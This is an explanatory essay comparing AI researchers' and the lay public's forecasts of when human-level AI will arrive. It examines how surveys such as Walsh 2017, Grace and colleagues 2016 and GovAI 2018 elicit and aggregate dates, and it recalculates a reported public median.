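# AI experts and the lay public on when human-level AI will arrive

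## How surveys turn opinions about human-level AI into dates

Human-level AI is a general term for machines that can do most or all human work at least as well as people. For over half a century, researchers have asked people to guess when it will arrive. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces the practice to 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. Most of them thought something like human-level AI was 50 or more years away. Later polls mainly surveyed specialists. A few also surveyed lay people, but their results point in opposite directions.

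Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of a news website when computers would match or beat an ordinary person at most human jobs. The median AI researcher expected the chance to reach 50% in 2061, the median roboticist in 2065 and the median reader in 2039. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, has found roughly the reverse, with experts expecting faster progress than the American public on most outcomes (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The pattern held in the spring of 2026, when the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters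 Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The two groups may have changed places in nine years, but the surveys also differ in their definitions and in the people they reached. Most LEAP questions concern particular quantities, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, rather than human-level AI as a whole. Even when two surveys ask for the same thing, a date like 2061 depends on how the researchers asked the question and how they calculated the date from the answers.

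### Two ways to ask for a date

Most people are unsure exactly when human-level AI will arrive. They might see a small chance within ten years and a much larger one within fifty. The chance that it will have arrived by a given year, plotted against time, forms a curve that starts near zero and never falls. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function. A questionnaire has no room for the whole curve, so researchers ask for a few points on it, usually three.

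In a fixed-probability question, the researcher names the probabilities and the respondent gives a date for each. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, put such a question to half of the respondents in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. They asked how many years it would be until respondents expected a 10% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing, then 50%, then 90%. The wording is preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. HLMI is the surveys' term for human-level AI, and each survey defines it differently.

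A fixed-year question turns this round. The researcher names the dates and the respondent supplies the probabilities. The other half of the 2016 respondents had to say how likely it was that HLMI would exist in 10 years, in 20 years and in 40 years. (The published paper gives the intervals as 10, 25 and 50 years. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, later explained the 40 as a typing error for 50.)

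Someone with a settled view would give the same probability curve in answer to either form of the question. Suppose a respondent's dates for 10%, 50% and 90% are 5, 30 and 100 years from now. A smooth curve through those points gives about 21% at 10 years, 37% at 20 years and 60% at 40 years, so those should be the respondent's answers to the fixed-year question. Real respondents are less consistent, and their answers to the fixed-year form tend to imply later dates.

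Respondents answering either form had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who thought a world war might set research back by decades had to ignore that risk. The dates are therefore a little earlier than the same people would give if they took everything into account.

Most surveys before 2016 gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for dates. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013 with 170 people working in AI, whose median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Walsh reused their question and definition.

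### From many answers to one year

The simplest summary of the answers to a question is the median, the middle answer when all of them are ordered from earliest to latest. Walsh's 2061 is a median, but respondents had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh got 2061 by interpolating between the listed dates, so it looks more precise than any answer the respondents could give. For example, if 40% of respondents had picked 2050 or earlier and 60% had picked 2075 or earlier, the interpolated median would fall midway between those two dates, in 2062 or 2063.

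Extreme answers barely affect a median. An answer of "never" is just ranked after every date. But the median date for a 50% chance uses only one of each person's three answers, so it leaves out what the other two show about how unsure that person is.

Grace and colleagues used all three. Their aggregate forecast starts by turning each respondent's answers into a full curve. They chose the Gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$:

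$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $F(t)$ is the chance that HLMI has arrived within $t$ years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. For each person they picked the $k$ and $\theta$ that brought the curve closest to the three answers, by the usual least-squares rule of making the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. With three points and only two adjustable numbers, the curve generally passes near the answers and not exactly through them. Then they averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents, year by year:

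$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%. Both forms of question yield points on a curve, so Grace and colleagues could also use this method to pool the two halves of their sample.

An example with three invented respondents shows that the median and the aggregate can differ. Each respondent's answers lie almost exactly on the simplest Gamma curve, with $k = 1$. On this curve, the chance of arrival within $t$ years is $1 - 2^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is the number of years the respondent gave for a 50% chance.

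| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 41 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 20 | 66 | 65% | 76% |
| Ben | 5 | 30 | 100 | 50% | 61% |
| Chloe | 30 | 200 | 660 | 10% | 13% |
| Average of the three | | | | 42% | 50% |

Ben is the median respondent, so by the first method the 50% date is 30 years away. At 30 years, though, the average of the three curves has only reached 42%, because Chloe's curve has hardly left the ground. It gets to 50% after 41 years. The same three people have produced two dates eleven years apart. (Neither is the plain average of their 50% dates, which would be 83 years.)

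If Chloe says 2,000 years instead of 200, and her other two dates grow in proportion, the median stays at 30 years but the aggregate rises to 48. If Chloe stays at 200 and Ana says 2 years instead of 20, again with her other dates in proportion, the median is still 30 but the aggregate drops to 24. So the aggregate can fall on either side of the median, depending on whether the outliers are early or late.

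I would not call either method the correct one, because the choice depends on what a reader wants to know. The median describes a typical respondent, while the aggregate gives the odds for someone who picks a respondent at random and believes that person's whole curve. Unlike the median, the aggregate depends on the assumption that human-level AI will eventually arrive, because every Gamma curve climbs towards 100% over time. A respondent who thinks it may well never come can therefore only appear as someone who thinks it will come very late.

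### The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues

Researchers usually compare later work with the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in May and June 2016. They contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views on AI timelines might otherwise have been more likely to reply.

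Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They asked respondents to set aside tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, even if no one had adopted them. Müller and Bostrom, and later Walsh, had asked only about machines that could carry out most professions at the level of a typical human. Grace and colleagues noted that this looser definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

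The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That sounds like much the same event, but this group's forecast didn't reach a 50% chance until 122 years in the future.

Walsh's AI experts also said 2061, but the agreement is partly an accident, because Walsh's figure is a median and the other is an aggregate. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a more comparable figure, a median of 2057 among respondents who answered the fixed-probability form. A later version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares this 2057 with Walsh's 2061 and 2065, describes the two questions as almost identical, and takes the closeness as a sign that the result holds for experts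 outside machine learning. That interpretation seems generous, because researchers who had to picture machines beating people at every task should have answered later than Walsh's experts, but they answered slightly earlier.

The single date also hides wide disagreement. The aggregate forecast was 30 years among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America. That 44-year gap, among people who publish at the same conferences, is twice the 22-year gap between Walsh's AI experts and lay readers. Citation counts and seniority did not predict researchers' forecasts. This makes the low response rate somewhat less worrying, because the researchers who did not reply had on average been in the field longer than those who did (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations. The two groups may still have differed in some way nobody measured.

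Other researchers have often reused the design. AI Impacts (2022) repeated both forms of the HLMI question in its next questionnaire, and the survey examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* used the same definition. But the 2061 date reflects what machine-learning researchers thought in the spring of 2016. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a later edition of the survey in which the 50% date had already moved from 2061 to 2047.

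### Who counts as an expert, and who as the public

Grace and colleagues defined an expert as someone with a recent paper at a selective conference. Walsh used much the same test, and added fellows of a professional society for robotics. LEAP's 339 experts include economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. The surveys differ even more in whom they count as the public. Walsh's lay group consisted of readers who followed a link at the end of an article about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's is about 1,400 people, mostly keen participants in earlier studies, whose answers the researchers reweight to match the population of the United States. None of the expert groups was chosen for its forecasting record. LEAP separately polls 60 superforecasters, people whose predictions in past tournaments, mostly about geopolitics, were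 unusually accurate.

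## Walsh's 2017 survey and the case that the public expects human-level AI too soon

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, was mainly interested in jobs. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47% of employment in the United States was at risk of automation within two decades. Similar studies later put the share at 40% in Australia, 69% in India and 77% in China. Frey and Osborne's figure came from a machine-learning program that sorted 702 occupations by risk. To train it, a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers met in Oxford and hand-labelled 70 occupations they felt confident about, marking 37 as at risk. Walsh pointed out that the accuracy of the results depended heavily on these labels, and therefore asked several hundred other people to classify the same 70 occupations.

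Walsh put the question about human-level AI at the end of the survey. He wanted to see whether people who expected it late also thought fewer jobs were at risk. He also wanted to put Müller and Bostrom's question to more researchers from mainstream AI and robotics, who he suspected would give later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. A survey from March 2016 had hinted at this. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. But superintelligence is well beyond human-level AI, and Etzioni offered only those four answers, so Walsh drew little from the comparison.

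### Three groups and one questionnaire

The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017. The 200 AI experts had published papers at one of two selective conferences, AAAI 2015 or the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The 101 robotics experts either had published at ICRA 2016, a leading robotics conference, or were fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. In an earlier version of the paper, Walsh mentions sending questionnaires to the roboticists until at least 100 had replied. Neither version gives a response rate.

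The lay group was 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. They had followed a link at the end of an article by Walsh about a computer program beating professional poker players. Walsh describes them as non-experts interested in the future of AI, which seems a fair description, but the paper's charts label them "Public".

All three groups answered the same eight questions. Each of the first seven listed ten occupations in random order, and respondents marked the ones they thought were likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. A link beside each occupation led to a description of the work and the skills it required. Walsh put the easy cases first so that people would not give up early. The first question combined the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's program had ranked most at risk with the five ranked least at risk.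 Each later question took five from each end of what remained, which left the borderline jobs for the seventh.

In the eighth question, respondents said when there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, which here meant computers that match or beat a typical human in "most human professions". For each probability, they picked one of eight answers, from 2025 to "never".

### The dates

Walsh's median years appear below, with the pair of answer options between which each median fell.

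| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 (2030–2040) | 2033 (2030–2040) | 2026 (2025–2030) |
| 50% | 2061 (2050–2075) | 2065 (2050–2075) | 2039 (2030–2040) |
| 90% | 2109 (after 2100) | 2118 (after 2100) | 2060 (2050–2075) |

The AI and robotics experts hardly differed. Their medians always fell between the same two options, and neither group was consistently earlier. The roboticists' median was two years earlier than the AI experts' at 10% and four years later at 50%. The two fields face different problems, so one might have expected roboticists, who see robots fumble with objects, to be much more pessimistic about machines doing most human jobs.

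The readers gave earlier dates than the AI experts at every level, by nine years at 10%, 22 years at 50% and 49 years at 90%. Measured from 2017, the median reader expected to wait 9, 22 and 43 years for the three levels, and the median AI expert 18, 44 and 92, about twice as long each time. Relative to the wait, the readers' three dates were therefore about as spread out as the experts', so the readers do not seem to have been more certain.

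The readers' date was also within the range of specialists' forecasts. AI Impacts, which summarizes these results in *Walsh 2017 survey*, found in a wider review that the median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2035 to 2074 across twelve surveys. Most respondents worked in AI or a related area, although some surveys probably over-represented optimists. Walsh's experts fall in the later half of that range, and the readers fall near the early end, one year from the 2040 date given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

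### How much precision the answers allow

All nine years in the table come from interpolation. If $F(a)$ is the share of a group that picked the year $a$ or earlier, and the median falls between the options $a$ and $b$, the usual straight-line formula for the median $m$ is

$$m = a + (b-a)\,\frac{0.5-F(a)}{F(b)-F(a)}$$

The formula needs a value for $b$. At 90%, the median answer in both expert groups was "after 2100", which has no end date. Walsh must have given that option a date to get 2109 and 2118, but the date is not in the paper. On the charts, the axis runs from 2100 to ">2100" to "never".

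The date assigned to "after 2100" makes a large difference to the medians. If Walsh treated it as 2125, the AI experts' median lies 36% of the way from 2100 to that date, and the roboticists' 72%. The same answers would have produced medians of 2118 and 2136 if he had used 2150, and 2136 and 2172 if he had used 2200. Walsh says the readers' 90% date was around half a century earlier than the experts', but with 2200 it would have been 76 years earlier than the AI experts' and 112 years earlier than the roboticists'. The answers themselves support only the looser claim that more than half of each expert group thought the chance of HLMI would reach 90% after 2100 or never, while more than half of the readers picked 2075 or earlier.

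The 50% dates are safer, since the survey offered years on both sides of them, but they also depend on the formula's assumption that everyone who picked 2050 expected an even chance by 2050 at the latest. Someone with 2055 in mind might well have picked 2050 because it was the nearest option. If everybody rounded this way, those who picked 2050 or earlier would include everyone with a date up to the middle of 2062, and the AI experts' median would move from 2061 to about 2073. The readers' median would move less, from 2039 to 2044, because the options around it are only ten years apart. The gap would then be about 30 years instead of 22.

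The direction of the result holds despite these limitations. More than half of the readers picked 2040 or earlier for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while more than half of the AI experts picked 2075 or later. Walsh reports no confidence intervals or significance tests for the dates, but with 200 experts and several hundred readers, sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

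### Jobs at risk

The experts were again more cautious than the readers about occupations, but the gap was smaller. On average, AI experts marked 31.1 of the 70 jobs as at risk within two decades, roboticists 29.0 and readers 36.5. The medians were 33, 29 and 37. The readers' median matches the 37 jobs that the Oxford workshop had labelled as at risk.

Walsh compared the averages with t-tests, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two populations had the same average. That probability was 0.096 for the two expert groups, too high for Walsh to conclude that they differed. It was below 0.0001 for the readers compared with either expert group.

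A difference can be very unlikely to arise by chance and still be modest. Within each group, individual answers had a standard deviation of 10 or 11 jobs, and the average reader was only 5.4 jobs above the average AI expert. If the experts' answers roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten AI experts marked more jobs than the average reader did. The experts were hardly complacent, either. They thought that more than 40% of these occupations were at risk by 2037. (That is not a forecast for 40% of all workers. The Oxford group chose the 70 jobs because they were easy to label, and Walsh made no attempt to turn the answers into a share of employment.)

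AI Impacts noticed that Walsh collected 548 responses from readers but included only 473 of them in the table of job results, without explaining why. The other 75 readers may have skipped some of the occupations. Walsh does not say how many readers answered the HLMI question.

Professional work divided the groups most. These are the four jobs for which Walsh gives percentages, with the two expert groups combined:

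| Occupation | Experts who saw it as at risk | Readers who saw it as at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |

The share who saw a risk was around 20 percentage points higher among readers than among experts for law clerks, market research analysts, marketing specialists, lawyers, physicians and surgeons.

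Walsh sided with the experts on all four jobs in the table, for two kinds of reason. First, Walsh broke jobs into their tasks. Software might take over an electrical engineer's technical drawing, for example, but Walsh thought it unlikely to design electrical instruments or coordinate manufacturing any time soon. Programs could already write short news reports, but were a long way from writing long, detailed technical documents. (Here Walsh disagreed with Frey and Osborne, whose program gave technical writers an 89% risk of automation.) Second, Walsh cited official employment projections. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of economists and electrical engineers to grow by 5–9% over the next decade, and the number of civil engineers and technical writers by 10–14%. This evidence is weaker, because employment also depends on how much of a service people will want to buy,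 and the government's statisticians were not obviously better placed than AI researchers to predict what machines would be able to do.

Walsh also plotted the number of jobs that people marked against their date for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those who expected HLMI earlier typically marked more jobs. Walsh took this as a sign that the two sets of predictions were consistent, and attributed the experts' caution about jobs to their later dates for HLMI.

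That explanation may be too strong. The chart has a single series, apparently for all respondents, and the readers outnumbered the experts. Since readers gave earlier dates and marked more jobs, some downward slope would appear even if the two answers were unrelated within each group. Separate lines for the two groups would have shown whether the link holds within each. Even if it holds among experts, their view of HLMI may not have shaped their view of jobs, since a general impression of how fast AI was moving could have produced both answers.

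### Walsh's argument

Walsh drew the hopeful conclusion from these results that, even where machines look set to displace people, "there could be more time to adapt to them than the public fear." Walsh wrote that robotics and AI still struggled to manipulate objects, reason with common sense and understand natural language, and expected these obstacles to delay the automation of many jobs. Society could use the time to prepare, for instance by finding ways for machines to assist workers instead of replacing them.

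Walsh warned that the public could be disappointed. Funding for AI research had dried up before, in periods called "winters", after progress fell short of what the public expected. To avoid another winter, Walsh thought more effort should go into managing expectations about the speed of progress and explaining the remaining obstacles.

The argument assumes that the experts were closer to the truth than the readers, but the survey showed only that the two groups disagreed. Walsh trusted the experts because they know the obstacles. This is plausible, since someone who has spent years trying to make a robot pick up a cup knows things about robots that a newspaper reader doesn't. But experts can know what is hard today without knowing how long it will stay hard, and Walsh offered no evidence that AI researchers had forecast their own field well in the past.

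Even if the experts were right, the survey is less reassuring about jobs than about HLMI. To a worker worried about unemployment, the date when machines will be able to do most professions matters less than the date when they will be able to do that worker's own job. Experts and readers differed by only a few jobs on which occupations were at risk, and both expected a great deal of automation within 20 years. Walsh acknowledged that the experts still saw a large fraction of occupations at risk. The extra decades in the experts' forecasts come almost entirely from the last of the eight questions.

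Walsh's readers may have expected too much, but the argument about AI winters also depends on whether the hopes of ordinary readers affect research budgets. The paper has no evidence on this, or on whether the hopes of investors and officials matter more.

Press coverage went further than Walsh did. *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion*, an article in CIO, a magazine for technology managers, said that predictions about AI and employment depend on how much a person knows about AI. Walsh did not measure how much his respondents knew about it. The groups also differed in profession and in how he recruited them, and either difference could account for some of the gap in their predictions.

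### What the readers had just read

The article that led readers to the survey may have influenced their answers. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished it on its blog. The article begins with the news that Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was about to beat four of the world's top poker players in a 120,000-hand match. It then lists other games that people had lost to machines, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016, followed by reading mammograms, transcribing Chinese and beating human pilots in dogfights. It says the list grows "almost weekly".

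Walsh then introduces the survey's subject by asking whether computers will eventually take over all the jobs. He cites the estimate that 47% of American jobs are at risk and invites readers to see whether the wisdom of the crowd can do better. Those who finished the questionnaire could nominate a charity to receive a donation. Just after the invitation, the article lists taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and poker professionals as people whose jobs are clearly under threat.

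Some of this probably affected the readers' answers. Readers who had just seen the 47% figure may have used it as a starting point, and their average of 36.5 jobs is 52% of the list. The roboticists, and presumably the AI authors, received their questionnaires directly and so answered without this introduction. They had almost certainly heard the news about Go, but they were better able to judge how little can be inferred about other work from a victory at poker.

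In the article, however, Walsh also explained that Libratus could play only against a single opponent, that AI was winning in "narrow focused domains", and that the 47% estimate had several limitations. He gave no date for human-level AI. The article therefore seems more likely to have influenced the answers about jobs than to have brought the HLMI date forward by two decades. Walsh could have measured its influence by sending half of the readers to the survey before they saw the article.

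The order of the questions may also have mattered. Respondents judged 70 occupations before they reached the question on HLMI, which was defined in terms of "most human professions". The median reader had marked 37 of the 70 jobs, just over half, as at risk by 2037, and so had more or less said already that machines would threaten most of the jobs on the list by that year. The readers' median date for HLMI was 2039. The median AI expert had marked 33 jobs, just under half, and was free to put HLMI at any later date. A difference of four jobs between the medians could therefore have led to a difference of 22 years in the median dates for HLMI.

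This is a conjecture that the data cannot confirm, because everyone answered the questions in the same order. Calling a job "at risk" also claims less than saying a computer could do it at least as well as a typical human. Nor can the question order explain why the experts' dates were so late. Machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues never saw Walsh's list of jobs, and their aggregate forecast did not reach a 50% chance of human-level AI until 2061. If the job questions distorted any dates, they more likely distorted the readers', and there is no comparable survey to check those against.

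### The career of a date

The experts' median soon became better known than the survey. Walsh's next book was *2062: The World that AI Made* (2018). Walsh told Baku magazine that 2062 was the median of the dates given by 300 colleagues, which fits the two expert groups taken together. Walsh settled on the title because 2062 was also the year Walsh's daughter would reach Walsh's age at the time. According to a review on Mal Warwick on Books, the book gives the experts' median for a 90% chance as 2112, a figure that depends on the same unstated end date as 2109 and 2118.

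UNSW (2018) left out the uncertainty in its publicity, with a news headline stating that AI "will match human intelligence by 2062". The experts had given 2062 as the year by which HLMI was as likely as not to arrive, and their median year for near-certainty was in the next century.

Walsh's own expectations have shifted since the survey. In *The World in 2062*, Walsh (2021) wrote that most AI researchers, Walsh included, thought machines might take 50 to 100 years to match humans. Counted from 2021, that means 2071 to 2121, so even the earliest date was later than the 2062 given in the book Walsh cited for the estimate. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) observed that many people's timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), used there to mean machines that match human intelligence, were "rapidly shrinking". One example was Jensen Huang, the head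 of the chip company Nvidia, who had named 2029. (In September 2026 Huang said that AGI had arrived, but gave no definition or test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted.) Walsh now considered it entirely reasonable to suppose that AI would match human intelligence within the lifetime of today's children, and thought it might even happen within our own.

In 2017 Walsh listed natural language understanding among the obstacles that would give society time. In an August 2026 interview, the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, he described using AI to digest the scientific literature and help prove theories, and said that scientists who did not use it would be unable to compete.

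## GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans and later polls of the public

Walsh's lay respondents were readers of an article about AI, who may differ from the general public. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) reported, as their main result, that the public saw a 54% chance of human-level AI within ten years. They also calculated that the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, 35 years earlier than the forecast of machine-learning researchers in the 2016 expert survey.

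### The sample and the question

The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 of them. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov drew a target sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and matched its own respondents to that sample on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the 2,000 so that people from groups that were still underrepresented counted for more. The weights also accounted for region and how people voted in the 2016 presidential election.

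Matching can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a liking for questionnaires. But this group was much closer to a cross-section of the country than Walsh's readers were. Of the 2,000 respondents, 742 had no education beyond high school, and 1,265 had no experience with computer science or programming.

Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that HLMI exists when machines can do almost all the tasks that matter in today's economy "better than the median human (today) at each task." The tasks included asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask. Respondents had to ignore work that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. This definition is stricter than Walsh's, which only required machines to match a typical person in most professions, but looser than the one in the 2016 expert survey, which required machines to outdo human workers at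 everything.

The survey used a fixed-year question, asking how likely it was that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces the wording. People answered with a slider divided into seven bands, from "very unlikely" (less than 5%) to "very likely" (more than 95%), or chose "I don't know". The analysis replaced each band with a single number near its middle, so anything from 40% to 60% counted as 50%. Unlike the researchers surveyed in 2016, respondents did not have to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference, if it had any effect, should have made the public's forecasts slightly later.

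The question comes near the end of the printed questionnaire. By then, all respondents had read that the United States and China were starting an "AI arms race", and about half had also read a warning about AI from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Respondents had just said whether they thought automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. A long run of questions about how powerful AI is may have made human-level AI seem closer, although none of it suggested a date. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned the warnings and have published their data, so other researchers can check whether the warnings changed the forecasts.

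### The forecasts

These are the weighted results from the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter of the report that deals with the forecasts:

| Chance of HLMI by | 25th percentile | Median | Mean | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 80% | 97% |

Americans disagreed about whether HLMI would arrive within ten years, with a quarter of them putting the chance at 30% or below and a quarter at 70% or above. They were much more confident that it would arrive within 50 years, by 2068. In the raw counts, 823 people, almost half of those who gave an answer, put that chance above 95%.

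Zhang and Dafoe averaged the respondents' probability curves to get a single date, as Grace and colleagues had done. The public's average crossed 50% in 2026, eight years after the survey, compared with 45 years for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

They left the survey weights out of this calculation because they had trouble combining them with the resampling procedure that gave the curve its margin of error. The omission can hardly have mattered, since the weighted and unweighted shares of each answer never differ by more than half a percentage point. The 2026 date also fits the table. An average of everyone's curves should pass close to the average answer of 54% for 2028, so it has to cross 50% a little before then.

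The public and the experts differ most clearly in their ten-year forecasts. In aggregate, the researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive within nine years. Of the Americans who answered the ten-year question, only 15% put the chance below 20%, and more than two-thirds put it at 40% or higher.

People who expected HLMI early were not necessarily looking forward to it, although Zhang and Dafoe describe the public's forecasts as optimistic. In the sample, 34% expected its long-run effect on humanity to be bad on balance or worse, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 27% expected it to be good. Wishful thinking therefore seems an unlikely reason for the early dates.

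### Where the 54% comes from

The median of 54% comes from people who gave no answer. The survey coded its seven answer bands as 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% and 97.5%, so no respondent's answer could have entered the data as 54%, and the median should normally be one of those seven values.

On the ten-year question, 255 of the 2,000 chose "I don't know" and 2 skipped it. Zhang and Dafoe's rule for summary statistics was to replace missing answers with the weighted mean of the rest. If $n_i$ people chose band $i$ and its code is $c_i$, the unweighted mean is

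$$\bar c = \frac{\sum_i n_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{94{,}770}{1{,}743} \approx 54.4$$

With the survey weights it comes to 54.1. So 257 people who had expressed no view went into the data at 54%. The table puts everyone in order, from the lowest answer to the highest:

| Answer for 10 years | Code | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 90 | 90 |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 164 | 254 |
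| 20–40% | 30% | 295 | 549 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 399 | 948 |
| Don't know or skipped | 54% | 257 | 1,205 |
| 60–80% | 70% | 425 | 1,630 |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 213 | 1,843 |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 157 | 2,000 |

The median of 2,000 answers, sorted by size, lies between the 1,000th and the 1,001st. Both of these are the mean, filled in for people who didn't answer, so the published median equals the mean.

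Without those 257, there are 1,743 answers, and the middle one, the 872nd, falls in the 40–60% band, coded as 50%. The weighted percentages put the median in the same band. This median was recalculated from the published counts, and Zhang and Dafoe do not report it.

The correction changes the description of the median respondent, who chose the band from 40% to 60%, labelled "equally likely as unlikely". A median of 54% suggests someone who leaned slightly towards yes. Of those who answered, 46% put the chance above 60%, 23% chose the middle band, and 31% put it below 40%. The correction does not show that the public's real expectation was four points lower, because the median would be about 56% if the answers inside the middle band were evenly spread.

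The 54% is sound as a mean, because replacing missing answers with the mean doesn't change the mean. But this rule doesn't suit a median when one person in eight has no opinion. Zhang and Dafoe adapted the rule from the standard procedures of a research lab at Columbia University and registered their analysis plan in advance, so there is no reason to think they chose it to get a striking number.

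Imputing the missing answers barely changes the longer forecasts. At 20 years, the median again falls on someone who did not answer, but the imputed value is 70.4%, close to the 70% median among people who did. At 50 years, the median is 87.5% with or without the missing answers, and the report rounds this to 88%.

The gap between the public and the experts would also remain under the extreme assumption that everyone who said "I don't know" or skipped the question thought HLMI had less than a 5% chance. The median for ten years would still lie in the 40–60% band, and the other two medians would stay at 70% and 87.5%.

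Another concern is that the median falls in the middle band, "equally likely as unlikely", which is an easy choice for someone with no idea. Earlier in the same survey, it was the most common answer for 9 of 15 global risks that respondents rated on the same scale. For HLMI, however, more people chose the next band up (425) than the middle band (399). Respondents also distinguished between AI questions. The 573 people who judged the risk of AI causing widespread harm within ten years gave it an average chance of 44%, ten points below the average for HLMI.

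Some of the answers look careless. Only 29 people put the chance of HLMI within 20 years below 5%, but 46 did so for 50 years. The chance within 50 years can't be lower than the chance within 20, so the second group should be no larger than the first. At least 17 people must have given a higher chance for the shorter period or not answered for it. They are too few to affect the medians.

### Polls since the release of ChatGPT

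GovAI surveyed Americans in 2018, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In three later polls, pollsters asked Americans when human-level AI would arrive, wording the question differently each time.

The first came from the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, as part of a series on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience (AIMS). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, describe how respondents had to guess the number of years until several kinds of AI would exist. They could also answer that it had already happened or never would. The research company Public First asked when someone was likely to develop an AI, either a program or a robot, "that is as smart as a human". Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report the answers in *What does the public think about AI?*

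The third is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute wants tighter control of AI, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems.

| When | Sample of US adults | What respondents had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | 1,099, from several online panels | "Artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years |
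| 2024, published in May | Nationally representative | An AI "as smart as a human" | 55% said by the end of the 2030s |
| 29 September – 5 October 2025 | 2,000, online | AI that performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | 49% said within 2 years |

All three groups gave early dates, and in calendar terms the dates have not moved much since 2018. GovAI's median respondent saw roughly even odds of HLMI by 2028. Five years from the AIMS survey is also 2028, and two years from the 2025 poll is 2027. Public First's respondents were somewhat later, with a median in the 2030s at the latest. The definitions differ too much for the agreement to mean a great deal. Still, the dates are well ahead of those that specialists usually give. In 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, expected AGI by 2050. (AGI there means, among other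 things, a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile.)

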